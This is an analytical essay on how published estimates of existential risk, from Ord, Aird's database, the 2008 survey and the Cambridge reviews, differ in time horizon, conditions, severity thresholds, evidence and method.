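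Estimates for new technologies have the opposite problem. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics converts to about 0.034% a year, starting in 2020. But he told interviewers that he didn't think such a catastrophe could happen in the following year, and that he expected the danger to grow as the technology matured, so the converted figure is too high for the early years and too low for some of the later ones.

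An estimate can depend on how the estimator spreads risk over time, even when they don't mention it. Gott's 2.5% chance of humanity lasting less than 5,100 years is about 0.05% per century. Beard and colleagues compare it with another doomsday argument, which gives a 20% chance that we won't survive the next century, 400 times as much. They attribute the difference to the version of the argument, the assumed length of human history and whether risk is constant or rises and falls. Estimators could repeat the calculation under several assumptions, but Beard and colleagues found that they seldom do.

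### Different assumptions about how people respond

Ord's one in six accounts for the efforts he expects people to make. In the interview, he also put the chance at about one in three if people mostly keep ignoring the dangers while their technology becomes more powerful. Aird had taken five other entries from that interview by May 2020, and he later added the one in three to his conditional sheet.

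Ord expects people to react as dangerous technologies mature, especially after near misses, and his estimate of one in six assumes they will. With little extra effort, he puts the risk at about one in three, and he thinks nearly all of it could be removed if humanity "really got our act together". He suggests that one in three should perhaps be the headline figure, since that is roughly how much risk people could remove. The compilations, though, put one in six in the row that readers see first.

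Beard and colleagues assume business as usual throughout. They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technologies and better government, but they add that economic growth can make global systems more fragile, which would raise the risk. Ord avoided business as usual for his main estimate because he found it hard to define. If spending on preventing pandemics has been rising for years, for example, business as usual could mean that spending stays at today's level or that it keeps rising at the same rate, and the two could lead to very different futures.

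An author who gives a best guess about a danger also has to guess how far readers will follow the book's advice, because a book that persuades people to take the danger seriously may lead them to reduce it.

Readers of Aird's *Database of existential risk estimates* argued about whether conditional or unconditional estimates are more useful. One commented that unconditional estimates don't bear directly on decisions. In the reader's example, Alice tells Bob that there is a 5% chance that everyone will die from some cause. That 5% already accounts for everything Bob and the rest of humanity will do about it, so Bob may dismiss it as nonsense or accept it as fate. He might take it more seriously if Alice told him the chance was 10% unless humanity acted.

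Aird replied that the conditional version can mislead too, because the chance could still be 10% even if humanity tries very hard, in which case trying would be pointless. He thought Alice should give both, for example 5% overall, 1% if people take the problem somewhat more seriously than she expects, and under 0.1% if they take it as seriously as they should. This seems right, because the value of an action depends on how much it changes the probability, and measuring that change requires at least two estimates from the same person. The compilations usually contain only one. Aird also argued that unconditional estimates help people choose between problems, since he would make different decisions if he learned that one hazard was 100 times as dangerous as another.

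### Conditional estimates

Some estimates assume a condition other than business as usual. Ord's 2% for nuclear war is the chance that a full-scale war, if it happened, would end human potential. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, so quoting the 2% without its condition overstates his estimate by a factor of 20.

One person's estimate can vary more with the conditions attached to it than estimates vary between people. Rohin Shah's unconditional estimate for AI acting against humans is about 5%. It rises to about 10% if longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, don't do more to prevent the problem. It rises to about 70% if AI capabilities advance in a sudden jump, though Shah said he was far more uncertain about this figure.

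Sometimes it isn't clear whether an estimate is conditional. Luke Oman co-wrote a study of nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Later, in 2012, he estimated the chance of the human population falling to zero at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Aird thinks, but isn't certain, that this estimate assumes a war that puts 150 million tonnes of black carbon into the atmosphere. If it does, the unconditional chance must be lower. It would be 20 times lower if the chance of such a war were 5%, which is Ord's estimate for any full-scale nuclear war.

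### Hazards, risks and thresholds

The Cambridge team first collected probabilities of hazards. CSER defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm, which it does only when it combines with a vulnerability (something the hazard can damage) and an exposure (the way the two come into contact). In a nuclear winter, the hazard would be the smoke and cold, one vulnerability would be our dependence on crops that need warmth and light, and people would be exposed if they lived where harvests failed. Ord doubts that nuclear winter would cause civilisation to collapse in New Zealand or south-eastern Australia, which have long coastlines and could do a lot of fishing. The same war could therefore be a disaster for most of the world but leave some countries able to carry on.

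Beard and colleagues define the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, and their review covers only probability. Probability would be enough if every estimate concerned extinction, because the severity would always be the same, but many of the estimates they reviewed don't. CSER later added conditional estimates, such as Ord's 2%, to supply some of the missing information about vulnerability and exposure.

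Seth Baum made the problem more precise in a reply to the review. In his summary for GCRI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he explains that researchers define existential catastrophe by a minimum severity, so its probability is the chance that some event exceeds that minimum. The calculation has two parts:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severity reaches the threshold, given the event).

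The probability of a nuclear war depends mostly on politics and military accidents, while the probability that the war would become an existential catastrophe depends on smoke, food supplies and how well the survivors cope. The threshold for what counts as an existential catastrophe affects only the second probability, but it can change the final estimate enormously. Baum points out that Beard and colleagues put the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, while other researchers put it at extinction. Two studies could therefore agree completely about the likelihood and effects of a nuclear war and still report very different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

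Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey shows how much the threshold matters, because it asked the same people about three levels of severity. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for at least a million deaths gives a rough idea of how likely respondents thought a disaster of that size was to kill everyone. The ratio is 1 in 2 for AI, 1 in 15 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for nuclear wars, 1 in 500 for nuclear terrorism and 1 in 1,200 for natural pandemics. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any one respondent's view. They vary too much for a single correction to turn estimates of global catastrophe into estimates of extinction. The threshold also changes the ranking, since natural pandemics are the second most likely cause of at least a million deaths, after war, but the second least likely cause of extinction.

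Extinction has a clear threshold, but nobody knows how bad a collapse would have to be for humanity never to recover. Ord has in mind a complete loss of civilisation everywhere, as in the world of 15,000 years ago, and finds it hard to see how a nuclear war could cause that. He notes that researchers at the funder Open Philanthropy have been more concerned with a return to a pre-industrial world. That would take a smaller disaster, but recovery might be less certain than it seems. Civilisation arose independently more than five times, while Wiblin pointed out in the interview that the industrial revolution happened only once.

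Hazards also overlap. Beard and colleagues observe that global catastrophes usually involve a triggering event, a wider breakdown that spreads it and a failure to prevent it. The survey's 4% for extinction through war presumably includes much of its 1% for nuclear wars, and Ord's estimate that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of existential risk includes risk that also falls under nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Adding up the rows therefore counts some catastrophes twice.

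### What arithmetic can correct

Differences in time horizon are the easiest to correct, provided the source gives a horizon and there is some reason to think the risk is steady. The May 2020 copy of the spreadsheet has columns that convert estimates to a century figure, but they return errors for Bostrom, Gott and 80,000 Hours. Bostrom gave no period, so his estimate can't be converted. The 80,000 Hours estimate has a period and failed only because nobody had entered the numbers in a usable form. For the other entries, the columns assume a constant yearly risk whether or not that makes sense, which matters to anyone who averages the results.

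A conditional estimate can be multiplied by the probability of its condition to give an unconditional one, if both numbers refer to the same event. Ord's 5% and 2% do, because he chose them to go together. Oman's estimate, if it is conditional, has to be multiplied by the probability of a war that produces 150 million tonnes of smoke. Ord's 5% is for any full-scale war, so it is only a substitute. CSER advises against combining estimates without carefully checking how they might interact.

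Assumptions about how people will respond are much harder to adjust for. Ord's estimate doubles under business as usual, but the doubling reflects his opinion of how well people will respond. Doubling MacAskill's 1% to 2% would attribute to him a view he may not hold, so the adjustment would have to come from him.

When entries measure different outcomes, we can usually use one only to set an upper or lower limit on the other. If the 2008 respondents were right about extinction, the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was at least 19%, which is already higher than Ord's estimate for a period ending 20 years later. So the survey and Ord disagree more than their headline figures suggest. Rees's 50% doesn't give even a useful lower limit, because only he could say how much of it he meant as existential catastrophe, and it might consist almost entirely of collapses from which humanity would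 recover.

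## How much evidence stands behind each number?

Even if every entry were converted to the same outcome and period, a reader would still need to know why each estimator chose that number and not one ten times larger. A percentage in a spreadsheet looks the same whether its author spent a year on it or a few seconds. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the 66 sources in their review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

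### Numbers from conversations

The 10% entry for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, comes from an interview on 13 August 2019, transcribed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. The interviewers asked how valuable it was to work on reducing the risk from advanced AI, and did not ask for a probability. He answered that it depends on how much of the expected future humanity loses by failing at alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what people want, and on how much extra effort would help. He then put alignment at "10% doominess". Asked what that meant, he explained it as the loss of expected value that Aird later recorded. He added that the figure was below 50%, and above 10% if advanced AI came soon.

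He said that better understanding might cut the 10% to 5%, and that one more person might contribute a thousandth of that change, or 1 in 20,000, which he considered a good deal. It would still look like a good deal if he had started from 5% or 20%, so he had little reason to choose the figure carefully. Someone who compares his 10% with Ord's 10% for AI, however, is relying on its exact size.

Christiano did have reasons for expecting a fairly low number. He argued that few problems can each reduce the future's value by a tenth, because a hundred of them would leave almost nothing (0.9 to the power of 100 is about 1 in 38,000). He also listed several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to avoid harm. There might be no real problem, people might manage to cope with it if they try, researchers might solve it in theory beforehand, people might decline to build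 dangerous systems, and an unaligned AI might not be so bad.

Christiano gave odds for two of these. He thought it about two to one that a non-trivial problem exists, and he put the chance of solving it on paper in advance at one in three or better. If the two were independent, about 44% of the danger would remain, and the other three saving throws would have to remove more than three-quarters of that to bring the risk down to 10%. He did not do this calculation, and he warned that the saving throws are correlated, since people who fail to solve the problem are also more likely to fail to coordinate. The interview therefore supports his general optimism better than the figure of 10%.

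"If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers," he told AI Impacts, adding that he thought his answers varied more from day to day than his views did. He also said that he sometimes anchors on his own earlier statements. Two years later, on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He could have made a fresh judgement that happened to be close to the old one, or he could have remembered the old one.

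Stuart Armstrong, then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave three estimates of humanity's chance of surviving AI in a single 2014 interview. According to Aird, he started with two-thirds, then gave 50% for an "actually superintelligent" AI and 60% for AI in general, and remarked that the number "fluctuates a lot". The interview was probably the podcast of 27 May 2014, since *Stuart Armstrong* (Danaylov, 2014) lists "humanity's chances of survival" among that podcast's topics.

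The last two answers are compatible, because AI in general includes systems that fall short of superintelligence and may be less dangerous. Only the opening figure changed during the conversation. Armstrong's numbers also vary between sources. His 2015 report with Dennis Pamlin gives 0–10% for AI causing an unrecoverable collapse or extinction within 100 years, and in 2020 he put the risk from AI at 5–30%, depending on how the question is phrased. These estimates may not contradict each other, since the 2014 answers had no time limit and the 2015 figure was a joint one. Still, a writer could quote Armstrong to support almost any risk between zero and 50%.

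Aird later added an entry of 33–50% for Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype and a funder of research on existential risk. Tallinn was speaking in a video interview about AI, and he may have meant the risk from AI alone or from all causes. He said he wasn't very confident, but he was fairly confident that the answer was in double digits. He then named 33% and 50% as "two obvious Schelling points", meaning options that people settle on because they stand out, and guessed that the truth lay between them. He chose these endpoints because they are simple fractions. The range he was fairly confident in, 10% or more, is much wider than the one in the spreadsheet.

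### Ord's table and Fodor's reply

Ord put far more work into his estimates. In *The Precipice*, he reviewed the evidence on each hazard before giving any numbers, and he told readers that the numbers were neither completely objective nor precise. He meant them to show "the right order of magnitude".

Taken literally, an estimate that is right to the nearest order of magnitude could be off by a factor of about three in either direction, so Ord's 17% would cover anything from roughly 5% to 50%. The 2008 survey's 19% and Rees's 50% fall inside that range, though they refer to different outcomes. MacAskill's 1% is well outside it, so he and Ord disagree even when the figures are read this loosely.

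The same margin applies to Ord's estimate for each hazard. He puts AI at 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, so their ranges overlap. He may be more confident in the ranking than in the numbers, but the numbers alone don't establish it. They do separate AI from asteroids, which he puts at 1 in 1,000,000. The estimates also rest on very different evidence. The asteroid figure is based on telescope surveys and calculated orbits, while the AI figure comes from multiplying two judgements, and nobody has a record of past cases for either.

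In 2020 James Fodor published a critical review of *The Precipice* with his own estimates. He put existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over the next 100 years, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate, and extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, about 17,000 times lower. Some of the gap comes from the narrower scope of Fodor's estimates. As Aird notes, Fodor's AI estimate covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out misuse and competition between powerful AIs, and his pandemic estimate covers only extinction.

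Fodor asked readers not to take his figures very seriously. He didn't think anyone had enough information for sensible estimates, and he offered his own mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord and which considerations mattered. *Key concepts*, from the Cambridge centre CSER, describes the estimates it lists as made "by different researchers for different purposes". Fodor's purpose was to argue with Ord's book, and an estimate of 0.002% would have done that as well as his 0.0002%.

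His estimates still have an advantage over the remarks, because he set out the inputs for others to check. In the comments, Rohin Shah criticised particular inputs to the AI estimate and replaced them with his own, which gave a substantially higher answer. Will Bradshaw similarly checked some of the pandemic inputs. The weakness of such calculations is that small differences in the inputs multiply. Halving each of five inputs divides the product by 32, although no single change looks extreme.

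### A model of nuclear war

David Denkenberger's entry appears to rest on firmer ground. He leads ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and he built his estimate in a public online calculator. The structure is simple:

yearly loss of future potential = P(full-scale nuclear war in a year) × share of potential lost if it happens.

Denkenberger drew on a 2013 paper by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler for the probability of war. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back through the failures that could lead to it, to study inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, such as a launch by one side that wrongly believes it is under attack. If he used their result without adjustment, his model leaves out deliberate attacks and wars between other countries, so its probability of war is too low for what it is meant to cover. Baum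 and other colleagues later extended the fault tree to all the important scenarios, but Beard and colleagues note that they did not calculate an overall probability.

The share of potential lost came from a survey that Denkenberger sent to 31 researchers who study global catastrophic risk. Aird records seven responses, including Denkenberger's own, which is about half the number of people who took part in the 2008 survey. The respondents had no more direct evidence about the long-term effects of a nuclear war than Ord had, so half of the model consists of opinions like those in the sections of the database that have no model. The result, 0.29% a year, looks more precise than it is.

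Anders Sandberg's adaptation of the model gave 0.051% a year, less than a fifth of Denkenberger's result. Aird lists only Sandberg's answer, so readers have to open both versions to see which inputs changed.

With the model, a reader can locate disagreements that three bare percentages for total nuclear risk would not reveal. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, so his estimate of the loss could not exceed 5% even if every such war destroyed all of humanity's potential. Denkenberger's yearly figure adds up to about 25% over a century, so Denkenberger must think war at least five times as likely as Ord does, whatever each of them believes about the survivors. Sandberg's 5% over a century is compatible with Ord's chance of war only if the chance that a full-scale war would end humanity's potential is 100%, and Ord puts it at 2%.

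### Models of engineered pandemics

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper on biosecurity contains two calculations, both of which have entries in the database. One is the chain of laboratory accident probabilities that Aird mistook for an estimate of natural pandemics. Its weakest step is the assumption that one in 10,000 pandemics started by such accidents would be an existential catastrophe. Assuming one in 1,000 instead would raise the result tenfold, and we cannot tell from past pandemics which figure is right.

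The other calculation concerns biological warfare and terrorism. According to Beard and colleagues, it assumes that deaths from such attacks follow a power law, a pattern in which the chance of an event falls by a fixed proportion each time its size is multiplied by a given amount. In symbols, the chance that an attack which has killed at least N₀ people turns out to kill at least N is

P = (N / N₀)^(−α),

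where researchers estimate the exponent α from the small attacks in the historical record. They can then extend the line to attacks that would kill almost everyone.

The answer depends heavily on α. If an attack has killed 1,000 people, the chance that it will kill 8 billion is about 1 in 580 when α is 0.4 and about 1 in 13,900 when α is 0.6. (These values of α are only for illustration.) This modest change in α alters the answer 24-fold because the estimate extrapolates from 1,000 deaths to 8 million times that number.

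The choice of a power law matters too. G. Bagus, estimating deaths from influenza pandemics for an actuaries' association, assumed an exponential distribution, under which an event 100 times the average size is practically impossible. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, an event 100 times larger than another is only ten times rarer. Both curves can look reasonable over the range of the data, which ends far below extinction.

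Aird lists the result for warfare and terrorism as 0.00019% a year, or about 0.019% a century. The table compares it with other estimates for engineered pathogens, converted to risk per century where necessary. The estimates cover somewhat different outcomes, but the spread is far too large for that to explain all of it.

| Estimator | Chance over about a century | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
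| Ord | About 3.3% | His own judgement, after reviewing the evidence |
| 2008 survey | 2% | Median guess of conference participants |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, warfare and terrorism | 0.019% | Power law extended from smaller attacks |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, pathogen research | 0.00016–0.008% | Chain of probabilities, using the corrected upper end |
| Fodor | 0.0002% | Product of his own inputs |
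| Pamlin and Armstrong | 0.0001% | Literature review, workshops and individual judgements |

The table shows no sign that estimators who share a method reach similar answers, as one might expect of the models if they gave a clearer view than judgement. The modelled estimates are in the middle, with judgements both above and below them. The two calculations by the same pair of researchers differ by a factor of between two and more than 100, though they cover different dangers and so needn't match. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 33,000, and both come from people who had studied the subject at length.

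### A limit from the fossil record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's upper limit on the rate of natural extinction is based on less theory and better evidence than the pandemic models. If the annual risk were at their limit of 1 in 87,000, a species would have about a one in ten chance of lasting as long as ours has, which is why they say the true rate is "likely" lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, gives a limit ten times lower.

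The inputs are an age and an assumption that the rate is constant, which leaves much less room for choosing convenient numbers than a chain of guesses does. The anthropic shadow is a possible objection, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it is unlikely to affect their limits.

The calculation gives only an upper limit, not a best guess. A yearly risk of one in ten million fits the record at least as well as one in 200,000. Over a century, the yearly limit of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.11%. Ord's estimates for supervolcanoes, natural pandemics and asteroids add up to about 0.02%, well below that.

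### Two answers from one model

Influenza research provides a strong test of whether models can settle a disagreement. Some laboratories alter flu viruses to see whether they could spread more easily, which critics fear could start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that risk in a 2014 paper that called for a moratorium on the work. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose own laboratory had studied how flu viruses pass between ferrets, replied in 2015. Beard and colleagues explain that both sides used the same simple model, which multiplies the probability that someone in a laboratory catches the virus by the probability that biosecurity measures then fail to contain it. Their answers differ by a factor of more than 10 million.

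The model has only two factors, so at least one of them must differ by a factor of more than 3,000 between the two papers. Small differences in rounding or in the quality of records couldn't produce a gap that large, which suggests that the two sides relied on evidence from different kinds of laboratories and accidents. Fouchier argued that anyone relying on past accidents must allow for the general improvement in safety standards. This is reasonable, since an infection in a poorly equipped laboratory decades ago may be a poor guide to the risk in a modern one built for dangerous viruses. But it also lets a researcher discard nearly all the accidents on record, leaving too little data to estimate a rate. The answer depends almost entirely on which accidents are counted as relevant, and the model doesn't determine that.

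Neither side was neutral, as one wanted the experiments stopped and the other carried them out. That doesn't make either estimate wrong, but it is a good reason to check the inputs before quoting the result. Checking takes some care, because in the 2024 reprint of the Cambridge review, the note attached to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate cites a different paper, by Inglesby and David Relman, on the deliberate use of biological agents.

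The same problem exists in milder form for hazards with long records. R. W. Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is widely cited in work on existential risk, but many volcanologists consider it pessimistic, and most other estimates are lower. J. J. Love compared his estimate of the chance of a solar storm like the Carrington Event of 1859 with Pete Riley's, and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

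This does not make remarks more reliable. A reader commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a forum post about a forecasting tournament, cited a survey of the public described in the tournament's results. Estimates of the chance of extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of a percentage. The reader took this as strong evidence of anchoring, with a percentage scale drawing people towards whole numbers and odds in the millions drawing them towards tiny ones. People who have studied the subject are presumably steadier than the general public, but Christiano and Armstrong both said that their own answers moved around. An unmodelled number can therefore change with the wording of the question nearly as much as a modelled one differed between Fouchier and his critics.

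A model is useful mainly because other people can find its mistakes. Anyone who multiplies the steps in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate will find the hundredfold error in the database. But if Aird had mistyped Christiano's 10% as 1%, a reader could have found the error only by checking the transcript.

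## How have academic reviews graded the evidence?

In three reviews between 2013 and 2020, academics judged the methods that produced the estimates, which is quicker than checking a compilation's entries one at a time. Thomas Rowe and SJ Beard worked on the last two, and changed many of their judgements from one review to the next.

### Comparing methods in principle

In 2013 Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel published *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They objected that researchers and commissions had called the risk of human extinction high without basing any estimate on a rigorous method suited to the problem. They compared seven methods that researchers could use, three of them new, but didn't grade the existing estimates individually.

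The simplest method is a holistic assessment, in which an expert considers everything they know and gives a probability, as Rees did. Other methods make the expert show more of their reasoning. The expert can divide the danger into mutually exclusive threats, then estimate how likely each one is and how likely it would be to end humanity if it happened. Or the expert can imagine ways for humanity to die out until no new ones come to mind, then estimate what share of all possible futures those scenarios make up.

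In a method called evidential reasoning, an expert judges how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, and can leave the rest unassigned. The unassigned share represents the expert's ignorance, which a single percentage would hide. In an example from Beard and colleagues, an expert might think evidence that humans adapt well to new environments supports a 30% probability that humanity survives the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that it doesn't, with 60% left over. The expert then combines this with other evidence using Dempster's rule, a standard formula that multiplies the figures together, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. If a second piece of evidence supported survival and extinction at 20% each, the combined result would be about 39% for survival, 22% for extinction and 39% unassigned.

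Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods by nine criteria, which Rowe and Beard list. They include the effort a method takes, whether it can model extinction itself, how transparent it is, whether academics and policymakers would accept it, and how accurate it has been in other contexts. Tonn and Stiefel found strengths and weaknesses in each method and didn't rank them. They recommended using all of them and giving the results to a panel of experts, who would make holistic assessments.

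Neither Cambridge review accepted this advice. Rowe and Beard worried that the panel would apply results from one method in contexts where they don't belong, and the 2020 review adds that combining all the methods would blur their differences and make the work more expensive. These are good objections to the panel but not to using several methods, because a researcher can keep the differences visible by publishing the results side by side.

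Hardly anyone has tried the more careful methods. According to Beard and colleagues, nobody had applied the threat-by-threat, evidential or scenario methods well to existential risk by 2020, though all three involve little more than writing down one's assumptions. Ord's table in *The Precipice*, which came out a few months after their paper first appeared online, is close to the threat-by-threat method but doesn't quite fit because his hazards overlap.

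### What is the number for?

Rowe and Beard began their 2018 paper by describing three purposes for making probability claims, which need different amounts of accuracy. Someone predicting a disaster, for example to price insurance or to weigh the cost of preventing it, needs a figure close to the truth. Someone setting priorities may only need to know which of two disasters is more likely. Someone coordinating a group, or trying to get a danger taken seriously, needs a figure that enough people will accept, and an extreme upper or lower limit may be enough.

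Several numbers in the compilations belong to the last group, including Hellman's later estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next century. Rowe and Beard think he chose a low figure because he expected governments to agree on it more easily. They similarly read Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that one in 10,000 laboratory-caused pandemics would be an existential catastrophe as a realistic minimum, meant to show that biosafety deserved more attention even on cautious assumptions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's result therefore differs from Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics partly because theirs is a minimum and his is a best guess. Aird's spreadsheet has no column for an estimate's purpose, so readers will only notice this difference if it appears in the notes.

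Wide ranges can mislead in a different way. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler gave a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If the rate stayed constant, that would be 0.1% to 99.9% over a century. Rowe and Beard warn that policymakers and journalists tend to reduce such a range to a single number, or to conclude from its width that nobody knows anything and the risk can be ignored. They argue that an upper end this high is a reason to pay more attention. That makes sense when evidence supports the high upper end. But the upper end can also be high because the researcher knows very little, so always setting priorities by it would favour the least studied hazards.

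One of the two remedies they propose is a "hierarchy of evidence" like those in medicine, which would rank probabilities by how arbitrary they are. Frequencies from historical records would usually come first, followed by judgements based on substantial evidence and a clear method, pooled expert opinion, the opinion of one expert, and finally an intuitive guess. They only sketch this ranking, and accept that some hazards, such as AI, may have no evidence from the upper levels.

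The other remedy is to state confidence separately from probability, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of 66–100% and "very unlikely" for 0–10%, while "medium confidence" describes how much evidence there is and how far it agrees. Ord's estimates might then read "1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids (high confidence)" and "1 in 10 for AI (low confidence)". Adding these labels would take an estimator a few seconds and would distinguish two numbers that look equally reliable in a spreadsheet.

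### The four criteria and the ratings

In 2020 Beard and colleagues replaced the nine criteria with four, and rated each method on a scale from Very Low to High.

| Criterion | Main question | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Does the method make good use of limited evidence? | Range of information and expertise, how the method turns these into a judgement, ease of adding new information |
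| Uncertainty | How well does it handle large uncertainty? | Whether estimators can state their confidence, whether the method ignores or compounds uncertainty, help in overcoming bias |
| Accessibility | Can small research groups use it? | Time, expertise and other barriers |
| Utility | Can people use the results to set priorities and explain them to others? | Credibility, useful numbers, insight into how to manage the risk |

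They don't treat the criteria as equally important, since the right weights depend on what the assessment is for. The next table gives their ratings, with asterisks on those they were less confident in. A rating such as High/Medium falls between two levels.

| Method | Applied to | Accessibility | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Total risk | High | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |
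| Extrapolation and toy models | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space hazards, particle physics, asteroids | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Fault trees | Nuclear war, AI | Medium* | Medium | Low | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | None | Low | High/Medium | High | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models | Pandemics, climate change, asteroids | Very Low | High | High | High |
| Individual opinion | Total risk, climate change, asteroids, nuclear war | High | Low/Medium | Very Low | Low |
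| Opinion surveys | AI, nuclear war, total risk | Medium* | Medium | Low | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | None | Low | Low/Medium | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Pandemics, nuclear war, total risk | Low | High/Medium | Medium* | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Total risk | Medium* | Medium | Low | Low |

**Analytical arguments** infer the risk from general facts about our situation. The best known is the doomsday argument. If we live at a random moment in human history, there is a 95% chance that at least 5% of that history has already passed. With 200,000 years behind us, humanity would then last at most 4 million years in total. The Great Filter argument starts from the absence of visible alien civilisations, which might mean that civilisations like ours tend to die out. Several sources cite a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for a probability based on this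 idea, but Beard and colleagues found that he never published it and that no copy is online. Beard and colleagues think analytical arguments are most useful for choosing a prior, which is how Leslie and Wells used them.

**Extrapolation** counts past events to get a yearly rate, and toy models multiply a few such rates together. The low rating for rigour is largely due to cases like the laboratory estimates of Lipsitch and Fouchier. Multiplying ranges can also make the result too wide. Hellman gave 10–50% for each of the last two steps in his chain, which multiply to 1–25%. If each lower end marked a 1 in 20 chance, and the steps were independent, the chance of both falling that low would be 1 in 400. Ranges based on old data can instead be too narrow, because they leave out changes such as modern air travel or better laboratories.

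Leaving out near misses makes rare disasters look too unlikely. Counting them gives researchers more data, but researchers have to use their own judgement to decide what qualifies. Rowe and Beard ask whether an aeroplane that misses a building by one metre is a near miss, and whether one that misses by two metres is too.

**Fault trees** connect failures with "and" and "or" gates. Suppose a disaster happens only if two safeguards fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the "and" gate gives a 1% chance that both fail. **Bayesian networks** can also represent links between failures. If the second safeguard fails half the time once the first has failed, perhaps because one fire would destroy both, the chance that both fail is 5%. Researchers can convert any fault tree into a Bayesian network, but they then have to supply a probability for every link, and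 many of those will be guesses when evidence is scarce. Nobody had used Bayesian networks to study existential risk directly, so the networks' high ratings are predictions, based partly on work such as a model of catastrophic floods in China.

**Adapted scientific models** start from a model that specialists have already built, such as the IPCC's climate models or one of pandemic influenza. They receive the highest ratings in the table, but only when the people adapting the model understand the original. Most such models aren't designed to study catastrophes, so the worst outcomes appear as outliers, and researchers disagree about whether to take these seriously or dismiss them as failures of the model. Beard and colleagues are sceptical of smaller projects that simply adjust the output of a well-known model.

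Estimates based on **individual opinion** could be improved. Most people can learn to judge how uncertain they are with a few hours of training, but few of those who published estimates indicated that they had done this. Experts tended to give a precise number and surround it with vague language. Having their name attached to the number can make overconfidence worse. Beard and colleagues also note that people often agree more readily with a well-known individual than with a group that includes that individual, which may help explain why the estimates of Rees and Ord are so popular.

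**Opinion surveys** can cancel out individual errors, provided the respondents don't share them. They also produce medians that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose three people put the chance of superintelligent AI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 90%, 50% and 10%. Multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of extinction, but multiplying each person's own estimates gives 9%, 25% and 9%, which has a median of 9%.

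**Weighted aggregation** gives more influence to people with a better record. In Roger Cooke's "classical" method, experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers know or can easily find out, and those who do well count for more. Multiple studies have found this more accurate than plain averaging. The Good Judgment Project, which identified the superforecasters, used the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. But no one can score a forecast of extinction, and the superforecasters' accuracy fell noticeably for events more than a year away. Weighted aggregation therefore gets a lower rating for rigour than plain surveys, even though it outperforms them elsewhere.

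**Enhanced solicitation** includes most kinds of structured expert elicitation. In the Delphi technique, experts answer questions over two or more rounds. After each round they see an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and experts whose answers are far from the rest have to defend them. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts debate openly but give their final estimates privately, and don't have to reach a consensus.

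David Manheim's unpublished 2018 study shows both the promise and the danger of pressing experts for estimates. He asked specialists in infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, and they disputed that it could ever happen. He pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease couldn't, and asked what properties such a disease would need. Most of them then gave answers that agreed reasonably well. One still considered it impossible, but now argued that public health responses would always be good enough. An outsider can't tell from the final numbers whether the others changed their minds because they thought the problem through or because Manheim kept arguing with them.

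**Prediction markets** let people buy and sell bets at prices that reflect their combined estimate of an event's probability. A bet on extinction can't pay out, because nobody would be left to collect. Beard and colleagues suggest markets on near misses instead, such as an asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit. Their example of an existing market is Metaculus, although its users submit probabilities and don't trade. In February 2018, its median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1%, from 96 participants.

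### What the 2020 review concluded

No method scored best on every criterion, and each has at least one rating of Low or Very Low. The review names Bayesian networks, adapted models and enhanced solicitation as the top scorers overall, and toy models and opinion surveys as the best of the more accessible methods. By the review's own ratings, fault trees should also be among the best accessible methods, because they match surveys on rigour, uncertainty and accessibility and score higher on utility.

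About 30 of the 66 sources (45%) relied at least partly on opinion. Beard and colleagues didn't find this alarming in itself, since many sciences use expert opinion successfully. But a footnote mentions a warning by the risk researcher M. Granger Morgan against using it for highly ambiguous phenomena, where there may be no reliable expertise. Extinction looks like such a case. Every source on AI relied on opinion, including one that used a fault tree, presumably because the tree's probabilities had to come from someone's judgment.

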